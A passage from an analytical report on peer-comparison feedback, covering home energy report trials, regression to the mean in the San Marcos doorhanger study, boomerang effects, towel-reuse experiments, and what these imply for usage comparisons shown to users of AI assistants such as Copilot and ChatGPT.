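They concluded that most of the lasting effect came from habits and from small purchases that the utility never saw, such as efficient light bulbs, but they could not separate the two. Sussman and colleagues, however, cite an earlier evaluation of a Sacramento programme which estimated that efficient equipment accounted for 40 percent of the savings.

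In later programmes, savings lasted for very different lengths of time after the letters stopped. In Pennsylvania, they fell by about 0.05 percentage points a month (0.6 points a year) and were gone after 20 to 34 months. Savings fell about as fast at one of Allcott and Rogers's three sites, the one with the fastest decline, but the Pennsylvania households seem to have started with a smaller saving and so reached zero sooner. At Puget Sound, one group still had 18 percent of its original electricity saving and 62 percent of its original gas saving eight years after its last report. Another Puget Sound group, which joined in 2008 and kept getting reports, was still using 1.3 percent less electricity than its control group in 2022.

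Using an AI assistant also involves equivalents of habits and equipment. A comparison might lead someone to connect the assistant to their calendar, or to learn a reliable way of having it check a spreadsheet, and either change could outlast the display by years. A comparison that only prompts a few extra questions that afternoon will probably need repeating the next week to have the same effect.

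### How often to show the comparison

Monthly reports save a little more energy than quarterly ones but require three times as many letters. J-PAL puts the difference at 0.5 percentage points, based on two utilities that randomly assigned households to a schedule. Allcott's study of the 111 trials also used two sites that randomly assigned schedules, and its estimate implies a gap of about a third of a percentage point over the first year.

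It seems best to send the first few letters close together. Allcott and Rogers estimate that a single letter with no follow-up would save about 23 kilowatt-hours in total, at a cost of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two years of regular letters would lower the cost to between 1.1 and 1.8 cents, partly because the savings would last longer.

After that, the utility can send reports less often. One programme in the upper Midwest eventually cut reports to two a year for the households still receiving them. Their savings fell only slightly, and each kilowatt-hour saved by continuing cost 0.7 cents, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 cents at the other two sites, which went on as before. Allcott and Rogers recommend that programmes of this kind repeat the message until people have formed habits, then send it less often. They note that nobody had yet tested this properly by stopping the messages at many different,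 randomly chosen points.

A peer display has no postage, so a product team has little financial reason to limit how often people see it. Nobody in the energy trials got more than one report a month, so the trials can't predict the effect of a figure that refreshes every time someone opens an app. They do suggest that once people have settled into the behaviour the display was meant to encourage, showing it less often would lose little, so it would be useful to know when that happens. Showing it less often would also spare the people who dislike it.

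### Email and apps

Utilities would save money by emailing the reports, and in early 2026 regulators in Rhode Island were considering making that the rule. But Sussman and colleagues say posted reports save more energy than emailed ones, citing the 2016 review and Illume's meta-analysis.

One trial points the other way. *The behavioural effect of electronic home energy reports* describes a twelve-month experiment with about 9,000 households in a deregulated American electricity market. It tested whether the results from Opower's posted letters would hold for other programmes and for electronic delivery. Although delivery often did not go to plan, the programme cut electricity use by 2.9 percent, and the researchers concluded that electronic reports work at least as well as posted ones. The trial was too small to settle that. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit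 the data reasonably well, runs from 0.76 to 5.0 percent, so the true saving could be anywhere from two thirds of Illume's average to four times it.

The trial closest to a display inside an app took place in Hanoi. Garg, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Cost Digital Interventions*, worked with the city's electricity utility. About 30 percent of its customers had installed its phone app. The researchers picked 45,000 app users at random and randomly divided them into three groups of 15,000. The first group saw a new graph at the top of the app's home page, with the electricity they had used that month and the price of the next unit. (In Vietnam the price rises in six steps as a household uses more.) The second group saw a gauge of their use and their bill so far, which went from blue to red as they used more than the month before. The third group kept the old home page. None of the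 groups saw a comparison with other households.

Neither display reduced electricity use on average, and the trial was large enough to rule out a saving of even 1 percent. Garg and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of attention. Everyone in the trial had installed the app, but only about 56 percent opened it at all during the five months the displays ran. People with the old home page opened the app on 8.7 percent of days, or between two and three days a month. The price graph raised this to 9.1 percent. Unlike a letter, which arrives unrequested, a display inside an app reaches only the people who open the app.

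Attention cannot be the whole explanation, though. By one of the trial's estimates, the price graph saved at most about 0.4 percent across its group. Only the 56 percent who opened the app could have reacted to the graph, so the saving among them would be at most about 0.7 percent. They seemed to use less in the second half of the billing month, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

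Perhaps they looked too rarely, or a price moves people less than a comparison with the neighbours would. They also had less electricity use to cut. Homes in the Hanoi trial averaged between 6.5 and 16 kilowatt-hours a day depending on the season, against about 30 in the American trials, so it is risky to apply results from American homes to other countries, or the reverse.

### A starting forecast for a peer display

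Before running a trial, a company that plans to show users how their use of an assistant compares with that of similar people could reasonably guess that use will change by about 1 percent, if nearly everyone will see the comparison. That is near the average for modern home energy reports, which millions of people have received and which offer tips and a money saving as well as the comparison. For someone who spends fifty minutes a day with the assistant, 1 percent is thirty seconds.

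If users see the comparison only when they open a certain page, its average effect is the effect on those who look multiplied by the share who look. Even a 2 percent change among viewers would change average use by only 0.4 percent if one user in five opened the page. The energy figures already include people who threw the letter away, so the effect on actual readers must be larger than 1 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

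The effect could be larger than this in an AI product, because a person can double their use of a chatbot in an afternoon, while a house has a fridge and a heating system that run whatever the neighbours do. The padding at Meta and Amazon suggests that some people will increase their use this way when their colleagues can see the count. The effect could also be smaller. Most home energy reports give the reader a chance to lower their bill, whereas a user who learns that they rank in the 40th percentile for messages sent may have nothing to gain by changing. There is no reliable estimate of how much any of these differences matters, so a team that expects a 10 percent effect ought to be able to explain which of them will produce the other nine percentage points.

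If the forecast comes from a pilot with volunteers or a favourite customer, the company should lower it before applying it to everyone. A forecast from Allcott's early sites would have needed a cut of a quarter to a third, even though it drew on ten trials. The safest assumption is that the effect of a display shown once or twice will fade within about three months. A longer-lasting effect is plausible only if the display has run long enough to change people's habits, and the energy programmes that managed this had been sending letters for about two years.

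## Who moves up and who moves down

An average saving of a little over 1 percent can hide large differences between households. Across Opower's early trials, Allcott found that the tenth of households that had used the most electricity cut their use by 6.3 percent, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3 percent.

Peer comparisons also have a reputation for backfiring, mainly because of the San Marcos doorhanger experiment. The households there that used more electricity after getting a doorhanger had previously used less than average, while heavy users cut back. Psychologists call such an increase a boomerang effect, in which people who were already doing better than the figure they are shown move in the unwanted direction. The evidence that the doorhangers caused one is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests, because every household in the study got a message of some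 kind, leaving no group without one for comparison.

### The San Marcos doorhangers

By 2002, nearly half of the 746 American colleges in a Harvard survey had run campaigns telling students how much their peers actually drank, on the theory that most students overestimate it. Some campaigns changed nothing, and a few seemed to increase drinking. Schultz and colleagues suspected that telling people the average moves those below it up as well as those above it down. By some estimates a fifth of students, and by others nearly half, underestimate how much their peers drink. Those students would learn from the true figure that drinking more is normal.

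The researchers tested this on household electricity use in San Marcos. They read each of the 290 meters twice within a fortnight to get a baseline, then sorted the homes into those above the average (here called heavy users) and those below it (light users). They matched homes with similar baselines and randomly assigned them to get either the neighbourhood average alone or the average with a happy or sad face.

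Two weeks later they left the first doorhangers. After another week they read the meters again and left a second message, and they took a final reading three weeks after that. Three households withdrew, leaving 287.

| Households and message | Baseline use (kWh a day) | Change in the first week | Change over the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, average alone | 21.47 | −1.22 | −1.03 (not significant) |
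| Heavy users, average and sad face | 20.63 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Light users, average alone | 10.38 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Light users, average and happy face | 10.34 | +0.24 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |

Both changes are relative to the baseline. For the later period, the researchers left out 41 homes that had not stayed on the same side of the average, so the groups in the last column are slightly smaller.

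When homes were shown only the average, heavy users cut their electricity use by about 6 percent in the first week, and light users increased theirs by about 9 percent. There were more light users than heavy ones, because a few homes with very high use pulled the average up. Weighted by the number of homes, the two changes almost cancelled out, and use across the 143 homes fell by about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per home a day, or a third of 1 percent. Schultz and colleagues thought a campaign based on averages would most likely produce no overall change.

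### What would have happened anyway

Even if the doorhangers had done nothing, we would expect two movements that cancel out, because unusually high or low measurements tend to be nearer the average next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A family may count as a heavy user because it had guests during the baseline fortnight, or as a light user because it was away for a week. Its use then falls when the guests leave or rises when the family comes home. Schultz and colleagues sorted households by their baseline and measured change from the same baseline, so some movement of this kind was bound to appear. Meter-reading errors were not the cause, since two research assistants reading the same meter agreed almost perfectly.

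It is possible to calculate how large the movement should be. If the overall average and the spread of use stay the same, the change to expect in a group that gets no message is:

expected change = −(1 − r) × (the group's baseline − the overall average)

Here r is the correlation between households' use in the two periods. It would be 1 if every household kept exactly its place, and 0 if use in one period was no guide to use in the next. The overall average in San Marcos was 15.03 kilowatt-hours a day, so the heavy users who saw only the average began 6.44 above it, and the light users 4.65 below it. If r was 0.81, regression to the mean predicts:

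heavy users: −0.19 × 6.44 = −1.22

light users: −0.19 × (−4.65) = +0.88

The actual changes were −1.22 and +0.89. A single, quite ordinary correlation therefore reproduces both halves of the famous result without any effect of the message. (This is a calculation from the published figures. Schultz and colleagues did not report the correlation or make this comparison.)

A correlation of 0.81 also looks realistic. The correlation between baseline and first-week use across all 287 homes, estimated from the paper's averages, standard errors and test statistics, is about 0.83. At that value, regression to the mean would account for nine tenths of both changes. But this does not prove that the doorhangers had no effect. If they pulled households towards the average, they would also have lowered the correlation. Without them it might have been 0.9, and at that value regression would explain only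 about half of each change.

The researchers may have had the data to settle the question. The second doorhanger reported each household's electricity use between the second baseline reading and the arrival of the first doorhanger, before anyone had seen a message. If the light users' consumption had already risen by then, the comparison cannot have caused the increase. The paper does not give the averages for that period, but it does say that 41 of the 287 homes were not consistently above or below the average in the two rounds of feedback. If both rounds covered use from before the first doorhanger, as the description of the procedure implies, then one home in seven crossed the average before receiving any message.

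One result is harder to explain by regression. The light users who remained after the researchers dropped those 41 homes had been below average twice in a row, so their use should have drifted back up less. Yet in the last three weeks, those who saw only the average were still using 0.98 kilowatt-hours a day more than at baseline.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed how easily regression can be mistaken for social influence. They asked 13 students to rate 280 photographs of faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the students were meant to believe that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen, hidden inside a black box. Half an hour later they rated the faces again. The standard analysis found that the students had moved strongly towards the group's opinion, although they had never seen it. The effect disappeared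 once Yu and Chen adjusted for the first ratings.

A large sample does not prevent this kind of mistake. In Minnesota, Allcott made a before-and-after comparison of the roughly 39,000 households that got no reports, adjusting for weather and season. He found a statistically significant "saving" of 0.57 percent, nearly a third of the true effect of the reports.

### What the happy face can show

The San Marcos trial had no untreated group, but the researchers randomly chose which households got a face. Regression to the mean should affect light users with and without a face alike, since their baselines were nearly identical. Any difference between the two groups larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the happy face.

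In the first week, light users who saw only the average increased their use by 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day more than those who also got a happy face. Researchers usually divide such a gap by its standard error to get a statistic called t, and generally call the gap statistically significant if t is about 2 or more. Here t was about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 15 percent of the time. Over the next three weeks the gap was 0.88 kilowatt-hours a day and t was about 2.0, which just reaches the threshold.

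These are also calculations from the published figures. Schultz and colleagues compared each group with its own baseline and found a statistically significant rise in one group but not in the other. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it appears, because a result just above the significance threshold can be almost the same as one just below it.

Even if the gap is real, it has two possible explanations. The average may have encouraged light users to use more, and the happy face may have cancelled that effect. Or their use would have risen by about 0.8 kilowatt-hours even without the doorhanger, and the happy face persuaded them to hold it down. The happy face is useful in both cases, but showing the average alone does harm only in the first. An untreated group would have shown which explanation was true.

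In their 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues list the boomerang effect among the experiment's three key findings and do not mention regression to the mean. By then other researchers had run similar experiments with the missing control groups. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015), by Verkooijen and colleagues, describes two studies modelled on San Marcos. The researchers recorded how much fruit students ate in one study and how many unhealthy snacks they ate in the other, then classified each student as above or below average. A week later they told half of each group how they compared with the norm and told the others nothing. In both studies, the students who got the message changed no more than those who did not.

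These null results make regression to the mean a more plausible explanation of the San Marcos result, but two studies of students' food can't rule out that comparisons affect light users of electricity. The food studies also found no effect on above-average students, whereas the utility trials clearly show that home energy reports affect heavy users.

### Heavy and light users in the Opower trials

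Allcott found that the reports cut energy use by 6.3 percent among the heaviest users and 0.3 percent among the lightest. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because he compared heavy users who got reports with heavy users who did not, and both groups drift towards the average to the same extent. The pattern was almost the same in Minnesota, with a cut of 6.4 percent in the top tenth and close to zero in the bottom two tenths.

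List, Metcalfe and colleagues found similar results in a more recent trial with Opower, which covered nearly 200,000 households in the north-eastern United States (*Harnessing Policy Complementarities to Conserve Energy*, 2017). The reports cut electricity use by about 1.3 percent on average, with larger cuts among households that had been using more than the median.

Light users may respond less because they have less to cut. Allcott offers this explanation, but he notes that a boomerang effect would produce the same pattern. If some light users consume more energy after learning that they are doing well while others follow the energy-saving tips, the average change will be near zero.

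List and colleagues found some evidence that light users can cut further. They offered a random group of report recipients points, worth about a cent each, for every kilowatt-hour saved, to spend on gift cards and similar goods. Light users were especially likely to sign up. The researchers estimate that joining the scheme cut monthly use by an extra 5 percent, but the figure is imprecise because few households joined. If light users can save more when paid, the reports' small effect on them can't be entirely because they have nothing left to cut.

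Allcott also tested more directly for a boomerang effect, using the fixed cut-off between Opower's "great" and "good" ratings. Households just on either side of the cut-off are practically identical except for the rating they get. If strong approval keeps light users from relaxing, those that narrowly miss "great" should go on to use more energy than those that narrowly earn it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design, which is unrelated to regression to the mean.

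The Minnesota data were too imprecise to show an effect of the ratings or to rule out a fairly large one. Allcott again found no significant effect after adding the later trials. He concluded that the ratings had done little to stop light users from increasing their use.

Every Opower report carried a rating, so the discontinuity compares strong approval with mild approval. No light user got the average without any approval, so neither the discontinuity nor the small saving among the lightest users shows that a bare average is safe. Perhaps there was no boomerang effect to prevent, or perhaps "good" prevented it as well as "great" did. Opower softened the wording for a random half of the Minnesota recipients, but only in the message to heavy users.

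Sorting households by total use also makes the boomerang effect harder to detect, because the effect concerns people who use less than the figure they are shown. A tiny house may use very little electricity but still more than other tiny houses.

Knittel and Stolper (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, studied a programme that repeatedly sent households messages about saving energy. The messages cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month. To see how the effect varied, they used a causal forest, an algorithm that sorts households into many small groups by their characteristics and estimates the effect in each. In their draft, the predicted effects ranged from a cut of 30 kilowatt-hours to an increase of 10. The households with predicted increases were those that had been using less than similar neighbours, which Knittel and Stolper called suggestive evidence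 of a boomerang effect.

In the published version, Knittel and Stolper (2025) no longer predict an increase in energy use for any household. The predicted cuts range from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours a month, and the average is still 9. Any increase is unlikely to be large, because whether the analysis predicts one depends so much on its details.

Utilities can use the difference between heavy and light users to decide who gets reports. Allcott calculated that if a utility could send reports to only half its eligible customers, choosing those likely to respond most would make the programme twice as cost-effective as choosing at random. Utilities that do this will also mostly avoid sending reports to the people most at risk of a boomerang effect.

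### Political views

*Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology* (Costa and Kahn, April 2010) reported a different kind of backfire. Costa and Kahn tried to match the electricity records of about 80,000 Californian households, roughly 34,000 of which got home energy reports, to voter registrations and donation records, but could match only about half the households to a voter. They estimated that the reports led a Democratic household with several signs of environmental commitment to cut its electricity use by 3 percent, and led a Republican household that did not pay extra for renewable electricity or donate to environmental groups to increase its use by 1 percent.

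They suggested that some conservatives acted out of defiance, and recalled that the radio host Rush Limbaugh had urged listeners to switch on all their lights for Earth Hour. They also mentioned a more ordinary boomerang effect, in which people learn that they have been using less energy than normal and then use more.

Within weeks, Scientific American's *Not So Conservative When It Comes to Saving Energy* reported that feedback could backfire with some Republicans. Schultz and colleagues' 2018 retrospective repeats the claim for some conservative households that used more energy than the norm.

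In their revised version, Costa and Kahn no longer find the increase. They estimate that conservatives with no sign of environmental commitment, living in the least liberal neighbourhoods, cut their use by 1.1 percent. The most committed liberals cut theirs by 3.6 percent, but they made up less than 1 percent of the sample. Registered liberals in liberal neighbourhoods, about a quarter of the sample, are a fairer comparison, and they cut theirs by 2.1 percent. Politics still seems to affect how much people respond to the reports, but the evidence that the reports make conservatives use more energy is very weak.

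Costa and Kahn also used the cut-offs between ratings to compare households. Conservatives rated "good" seemed to increase their energy use by 5.7 percent compared with those rated "room for improvement", and liberals by 0.9 percent. The margins of error were so wide that neither figure could be distinguished from zero.

The study found the clearest unwelcome reactions among heavy users, whatever their political party. Only 2 percent of recipients opted out of the reports, but households that used more electricity than their neighbours were 65 percent more likely to do so. In a survey, they were also 38 percent more likely to say they disliked the reports. Heavy users save the most electricity and like the reports least, so a company that judges a peer display by how much users like it may remove it for the people whose behaviour it changes.

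### What people believed beforehand

If comparisons work by informing people, those with mistaken beliefs should react most. Byrne, La Nauze and Martin (2014), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, ran an experiment with electricity customers that accounted for what they had believed about their relative use before seeing any figures. Most had been wrong. Those who had overestimated their relative use responded by temporarily using more electricity, while those who had underestimated it took steps that led to lasting savings.

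In the published version, Byrne and colleagues (2018) add that heavy users tended to underestimate their relative use and light users to overestimate it, so the comparison was good news mostly for light users. This supports the boomerang effect better than the San Marcos trial does because it also suggests a mechanism. A light user who had thought her use was average learns that it is well below average and becomes less careful about running the tumble dryer, while one who already knew this has no reason to change.

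A designer who knows only how people behave cannot tell who will react to a comparison. Suppose two users of an AI assistant are both in the 30th percentile for time spent on it. If one guessed the 60th and the other the 10th, seeing the real figure will reassure the first and may alarm the second. Asking people to guess before they see the figure would show how many will find it reassuring.

### When the comparison discourages

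People who compare badly with the group can also move the wrong way. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions*, studied employees saving little or nothing in their company's 401(k), the standard American workplace pension account. The employees got a simple form for joining the plan or raising their contributions. Some forms, chosen at random, also included the share of colleagues of similar age who had joined, or the share of members of similar age who were contributing at least 6 percent of their pay.

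Among employees who were not in the plan and whom the company could not enrol automatically, those who saw the figure about their colleagues saved less than those who got the plain form. The higher the figure, the less they saved. Beshears and colleagues think these employees were discouraged to learn how far behind they were. This is not a boomerang effect, because the employees were doing worse than the colleagues described on the form.

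The result comes from a randomised trial with a comparison group, so regression to the mean cannot explain it. But it holds only for some employees. In an earlier version of the paper, Beshears and colleagues describe the employees who reacted badly as unionised, and report no significant effect among employees who had previously opted out of automatic enrolment. Discouragement may therefore depend on the workplace as much as on the peer figure employees are shown.

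The energy trials do not show anything similar among heavy users as a group, perhaps because saving a little electricity is easy. A household that uses twice as much as its neighbours can start cutting back tonight by turning off a heater, while an employee who has saved nothing by 50 may feel it is too late to catch up. If this is right, discouragement is most likely where the gap is wide and closing it takes sustained effort or money.

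### Who is at risk from a peer display

For an AI product, the evidence suggests that the people most at risk of a boomerang effect are those who already behave as the designer wants. If a company wants its staff to use an assistant more, those are the regular users, who may see a high percentile and decide they have done enough. If an app is meant to help people spend less time chatting late at night, they are the people who rarely do so.

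The effect could do harm where the behaviour is a precaution. Suppose an assistant's makers want people to check its answers, so they display the message "Users like you check 3 answers in 10". Someone who never checks may start to. A nurse who has been checking 9 in 10 may conclude that she is wasting her time. The average could rise while the most careful users became less careful.

The size of such an effect is hard to forecast. The Opower trials suggest that it is small or absent when light users also get a word of approval, but Byrne and colleagues found an increase in energy use among people who had thought they were doing worse than they were. Caution makes sense because a company can often avoid the risk easily. It already knows which users are doing well, so it can leave out the comparison for them, or at least tell them they are doing well.

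A chatbot that makes a passing remark usually cannot take this precaution. Opower knew each household's meter reading before it chose the rating. An assistant that mentions, perhaps unasked, that most adults have a few drinks a week may not know whether the user drinks every night or quit last month. To someone who has quit, the remark makes abstaining look unusual, as Schultz and colleagues feared the college posters would.

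A company that judges its display by comparing users before and after will probably see a boomerang effect even if there isn't one. People's use of a chatbot is likely to vary more from week to week than a home's electricity use, since homes have appliances such as fridges that run constantly. Suppose the average user sends 40 messages a week and the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5. Without any display, users who sent 60 messages last week will average about 50 this week, and those who sent 20 will average about 30. If the company had shown everyone their percentile between those weeks, its analysts could easily conclude that the percentiles had motivated the light users and made the heavy users complacent.

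## Choosing the peer group and the number to show

A household can look wasteful compared with one group of homes and thrifty compared with another, and both comparisons can be accurate. A designer who shows a peer comparison therefore has to choose which peer group to use and how to summarise its behaviour in one number.

### What makes another home similar

Home energy reports match homes mainly on things the household can't easily change, such as location, heating fuel and floor area. Nearby houses have the same weather. A house with electric heating uses far more electricity in January than one with a gas boiler, and a large house needs more heating than a small one. After matching, more of the remaining gap comes from habits and appliances, which the household can change.

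These criteria leave out who lives in the home. A couple with three children and a retired widow may live in identical houses, and the family will look wasteful every month because five people take more showers than one. Sussman and colleagues recommend comparing "similar people in similar buildings" and describing the group to the reader. Suppliers can already combine records of a home's size and age with information about its occupants to choose tips, so matching on occupants is practical, though privacy rules and customers' reactions may limit it.

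The bar for efficient homes gives thrifty households something to aim for. A household that used 700 kilowatt-hours might relax on learning that the average was 780, but 700 is still well above the 500 used by an efficient group. But the efficient homes are chosen for their low use, and some of them may have used little because the residents were away that month.

Sussman and colleagues also cite research in which households saved more when they were compared with others whose past energy use was similar. Some suppliers already do this. Efficient customers then see other efficient customers, which gives them less reason to use more energy, but the method matches people on the behaviour the comparison is meant to change. An AI assistant that did the same would compare heavy users only with other heavy users, so someone who had stopped writing their own emails would look typical. Matching on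 job or type of task avoids this problem.

### Does a closer group have more influence?

The best-known evidence comes from *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008), which tested signs on the towel racks of 190 rooms in an American hotel. Some signs asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. Others added that almost 75 percent of guests did so. On the first day they could reuse a towel, 44.1 percent of guests who saw the figure did, against 35.1 percent of those who saw only the environmental appeal. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

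A second experiment in the same hotel varied the group. The 75 percent referred to hotel guests, to fellow citizens, to men and women, or to people who had stayed in the same room. Reuse was highest with the same-room sign, at 49.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the other three groups combined and 37.2 percent for the environmental appeal. This was odd because the previous occupants of a room are no better a guide to sensible behaviour than the guests down the corridor. People also rated being a citizen, or a man or a woman, as far more important to them than being a guest in a particular room.

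The figure was doubtful. It came from the company that supplied the cards, and in the second experiment Goldstein and colleagues used it for all four groups and credited it to an earlier study that they call "ostensible". The towel signs were therefore closer to displays in AI products that assert a figure than to a home energy report.

Later experiments gave inconsistent results. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) describes a study at an American resort, where the figure for all guests did slightly better than the one for the same room, and another in the Alps, where the same-room figure did better. In the paper's own study of 724 guest stays at a German hotel, 78.0 percent of guests reused a towel after seeing the same-room figure and 85.6 percent after seeing the figure for all guests, a statistically significant difference that was the opposite of the predicted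 result. Overall, signs with a figure did no better than the environmental appeal (81.9 against 83.7 percent). Perhaps the figure had little effect because more guests were reusing towels than the 75 percent stated on the sign. A smaller study at a second German hotel also found that signs with a figure did no better than the appeal.

Researchers disagree about the combined evidence. In 2016 Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven towel studies and calculated a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning the results were about 37 times as likely if the norm messages worked as if they did not. Carlsson et al. (2017) replied that most of the original results were not significant and that the pooling method was flawed. They considered the evidence for any effect of the messages "at best weak", according to Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016), a blog summary of their reply.

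Sussman and colleagues say that reports would save more energy if they compared people with a group they strongly identify with. The towel experiments offer little support for this, because signs about what fellow citizens or men and women did worked no better than the sign about guests who had stayed in the same room. A similar group is still worth choosing when it makes the comparison fairer. A translator learns more from how other translators use an assistant than from the average of all users, whether or not she identifies with them.

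Very small groups also produce erratic figures. When signs at the American resort showed the true reuse rate for each room, the number ranged from 33 to 92 percent.

### Mean, median or top group

Suppose an assistant has five users, who send 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 messages a day. The mean is 10 and the median, the middle value, is 6. Suppose each user's daily total moves a tenth of the way towards the figure displayed.

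| Messages a day now | After seeing the mean (10) | After seeing the median (6) | After seeing the mean, if only users below it respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| Mean: 10 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

Showing the mean leads four of the five users to send more messages, but the heaviest user's cut cancels out their increases, so the mean stays at 10. Showing the median lowers the mean to 9.6. If the heaviest user ignores the display and the others respond to the mean, it rises to 10.4. When everyone responds equally, the result follows from one line of arithmetic:

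new mean = old mean + 0.1 × (figure shown − old mean)

Total use therefore falls if the figure shown is below the mean and rises if it is above. An equivalent of the efficient-homes bar would show the top fifth of users, here the one user who sends 30 messages. That would raise the mean by 20 percent, to 12.

Real users won't all move by the same fraction, and a tenth is far more than the energy trials would suggest. The last column is plausible if the display presents heavy use as an achievement, since the heaviest user then has no reason to cut back. The example still shows that a company can raise or lower total use by choosing which accurate figure to show.

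Whether to show the mean or the median matters more for AI than for electricity because the gap between them is probably much wider. AI use can't fall below zero but has almost no upper limit, since an AI agent can keep using tokens while its owner sleeps. The staff ranked on Meta's leaderboard used an average of about 700 million tokens each in a month. An employee who used 300 million might have been well above the median and still have learned that they had used less than half the average. A company can easily check the gap by calculating both figures for its own users.

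A percentile avoids the choice between mean and median but hides how far apart users are. The user who sends 8 messages ranks second of five, and would still rank second if the top user sent 9 instead of 30. A percentile also always puts someone at the bottom, even if everyone uses the product sensibly.

### Copilot Benchmarks

Microsoft's comparisons for its Copilot assistant are an example of a reference group built with some care. *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard* (zachminers, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the internal comparison. A manager can see the percentage of staff who actively use Copilot, the percentage who return to it, and its use in each app. The benchmark is the figure expected given the roles in the group.

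Suppose a department has six salespeople and four engineers. Across the whole company, 40 percent of salespeople and 80 percent of engineers in comparable positions use Copilot. (These numbers are invented.) The benchmark weights each rate by that role's share of the department:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 percent

If half the department uses Copilot, it is 6 percentage points below what its mix of jobs would predict. Comparing departments with the company average would penalise any that have a lot of salespeople. Microsoft matches on job function, region and type of manager, much as Oracle matches on heating fuel and floor area.

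The expected figure describes only what similar staff do now. If Copilot is of little use to salespeople, a department whose salespeople ignore it will match its benchmark, and one whose salespeople open it to please their manager will beat it. In a small company, the department's own staff may also make up most of the benchmark. The post does not mention whether Microsoft leaves them out of the calculation.

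The external comparison sets the company's share of active users beside the top 10 percent and top 25 percent of companies, either overall or among those with the same industry, size or headquarters region. The post lists no average or median, so about three in four companies will see only figures higher than their own. Such high figures tend to push use up, as with the five users. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in higher use.

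Each external benchmark covers at least 20 companies, and Microsoft calculates it with randomised models and approximations so that it doesn't reveal any one company's data. The minimum matters because either of two companies could work out the other's figure from their exact average. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it stores anonymised usage metrics for the benchmarks and that they can switch off access to the dashboard. The randomisation and approximation make the benchmark less precise. If the minimum applies to the whole comparison group, the top 10 percent could be as few as two companies, and with the added noise a gap of a point or two would mean very little.

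### ChatGPT's yearly recap

OpenAI's recap for 2025 offered individual users a much barer comparison. In Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025), a writer learned that he was in the top 1 percent for messages sent. He had already been trying to cut down, and the number embarrassed him. (This is one journalist's reaction, so it is no guide to how common that feeling was.)

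According to OpenAI's help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap was available to users with consumer accounts in six countries, though free accounts in India were excluded. Users also needed saved memories and chat history turned on, and a minimum level of activity that OpenAI does not specify. Business and education accounts did not get the recap. The page does not mention the percentile or which users it covers.

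Without that explanation, a reader can infer only that they sent more messages than 99 percent of some group. Someone who ranks 50,000th among a million regular users is in the top 5 percent. If OpenAI also counted four million people who had barely used ChatGPT, the same number of messages would put that person in the top 1 percent. Everyone who saw the recap had passed the activity threshold, so if the comparison covered all users, most of them would have ranked in the top half.

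A message count also doesn't measure how much time someone spent using the assistant or what they got out of it. One person may send forty short messages to settle on a recipe, while another may send one and receive a finished report.

### "Many others in your group"

Microsoft and OpenAI had usage records to draw on, but an asserted display may have no count behind it. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-day study in which 54 people received a daily message encouraging them to walk more. On some days the message was a fixed text, and on others OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote it. One of the four types of message was a social comparison, and its fixed version began "Many others in your group are meeting their walking goals".

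The model's input included each person's confidence, openness to influence from others, whether they focused more on gains or on losses, and a short note about their day. In one version it also included their recent history. It included no data on how much anyone else was walking. Song and colleagues suggest that future studies measure daily step counts, so probably nobody knew how many people were meeting their goals.

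The model then added details of its own. One participant received a message that others in the group were enjoying walking together, and another, who was preparing for an exam, read that "many peers are also finding creative ways to stay active". The researchers had instructed the model to avoid assumptions the data did not support, but their own example of social comparison was such an assumption.

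Users' ratings would not have exposed the problem, because readers can't check what "many peers" are doing. Participants rated all types of model-written message about 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 on average, and the fixed texts 2.6 to 2.8. The model's messages were longer, which may explain part of the gap.

### How well models estimate what other people think

A chatbot's guess about other people might still be good enough to use. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 people who had rated the situations. Three other models beat at least 96 percent of them.

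In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test than whether a model beats one person. They asked sixteen models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question, then calculated how many randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to be equally accurate on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, matched a random sample of 23 people on older surveys and 49 on polls published after its training. When opinion divides 60 to 40, a sample of 23 typically misses the true figure by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about 7.

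A guess that accurate might be good enough to say "roughly half of people", but not to tell someone that they are slightly below average. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Asking a second model is a poor check, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

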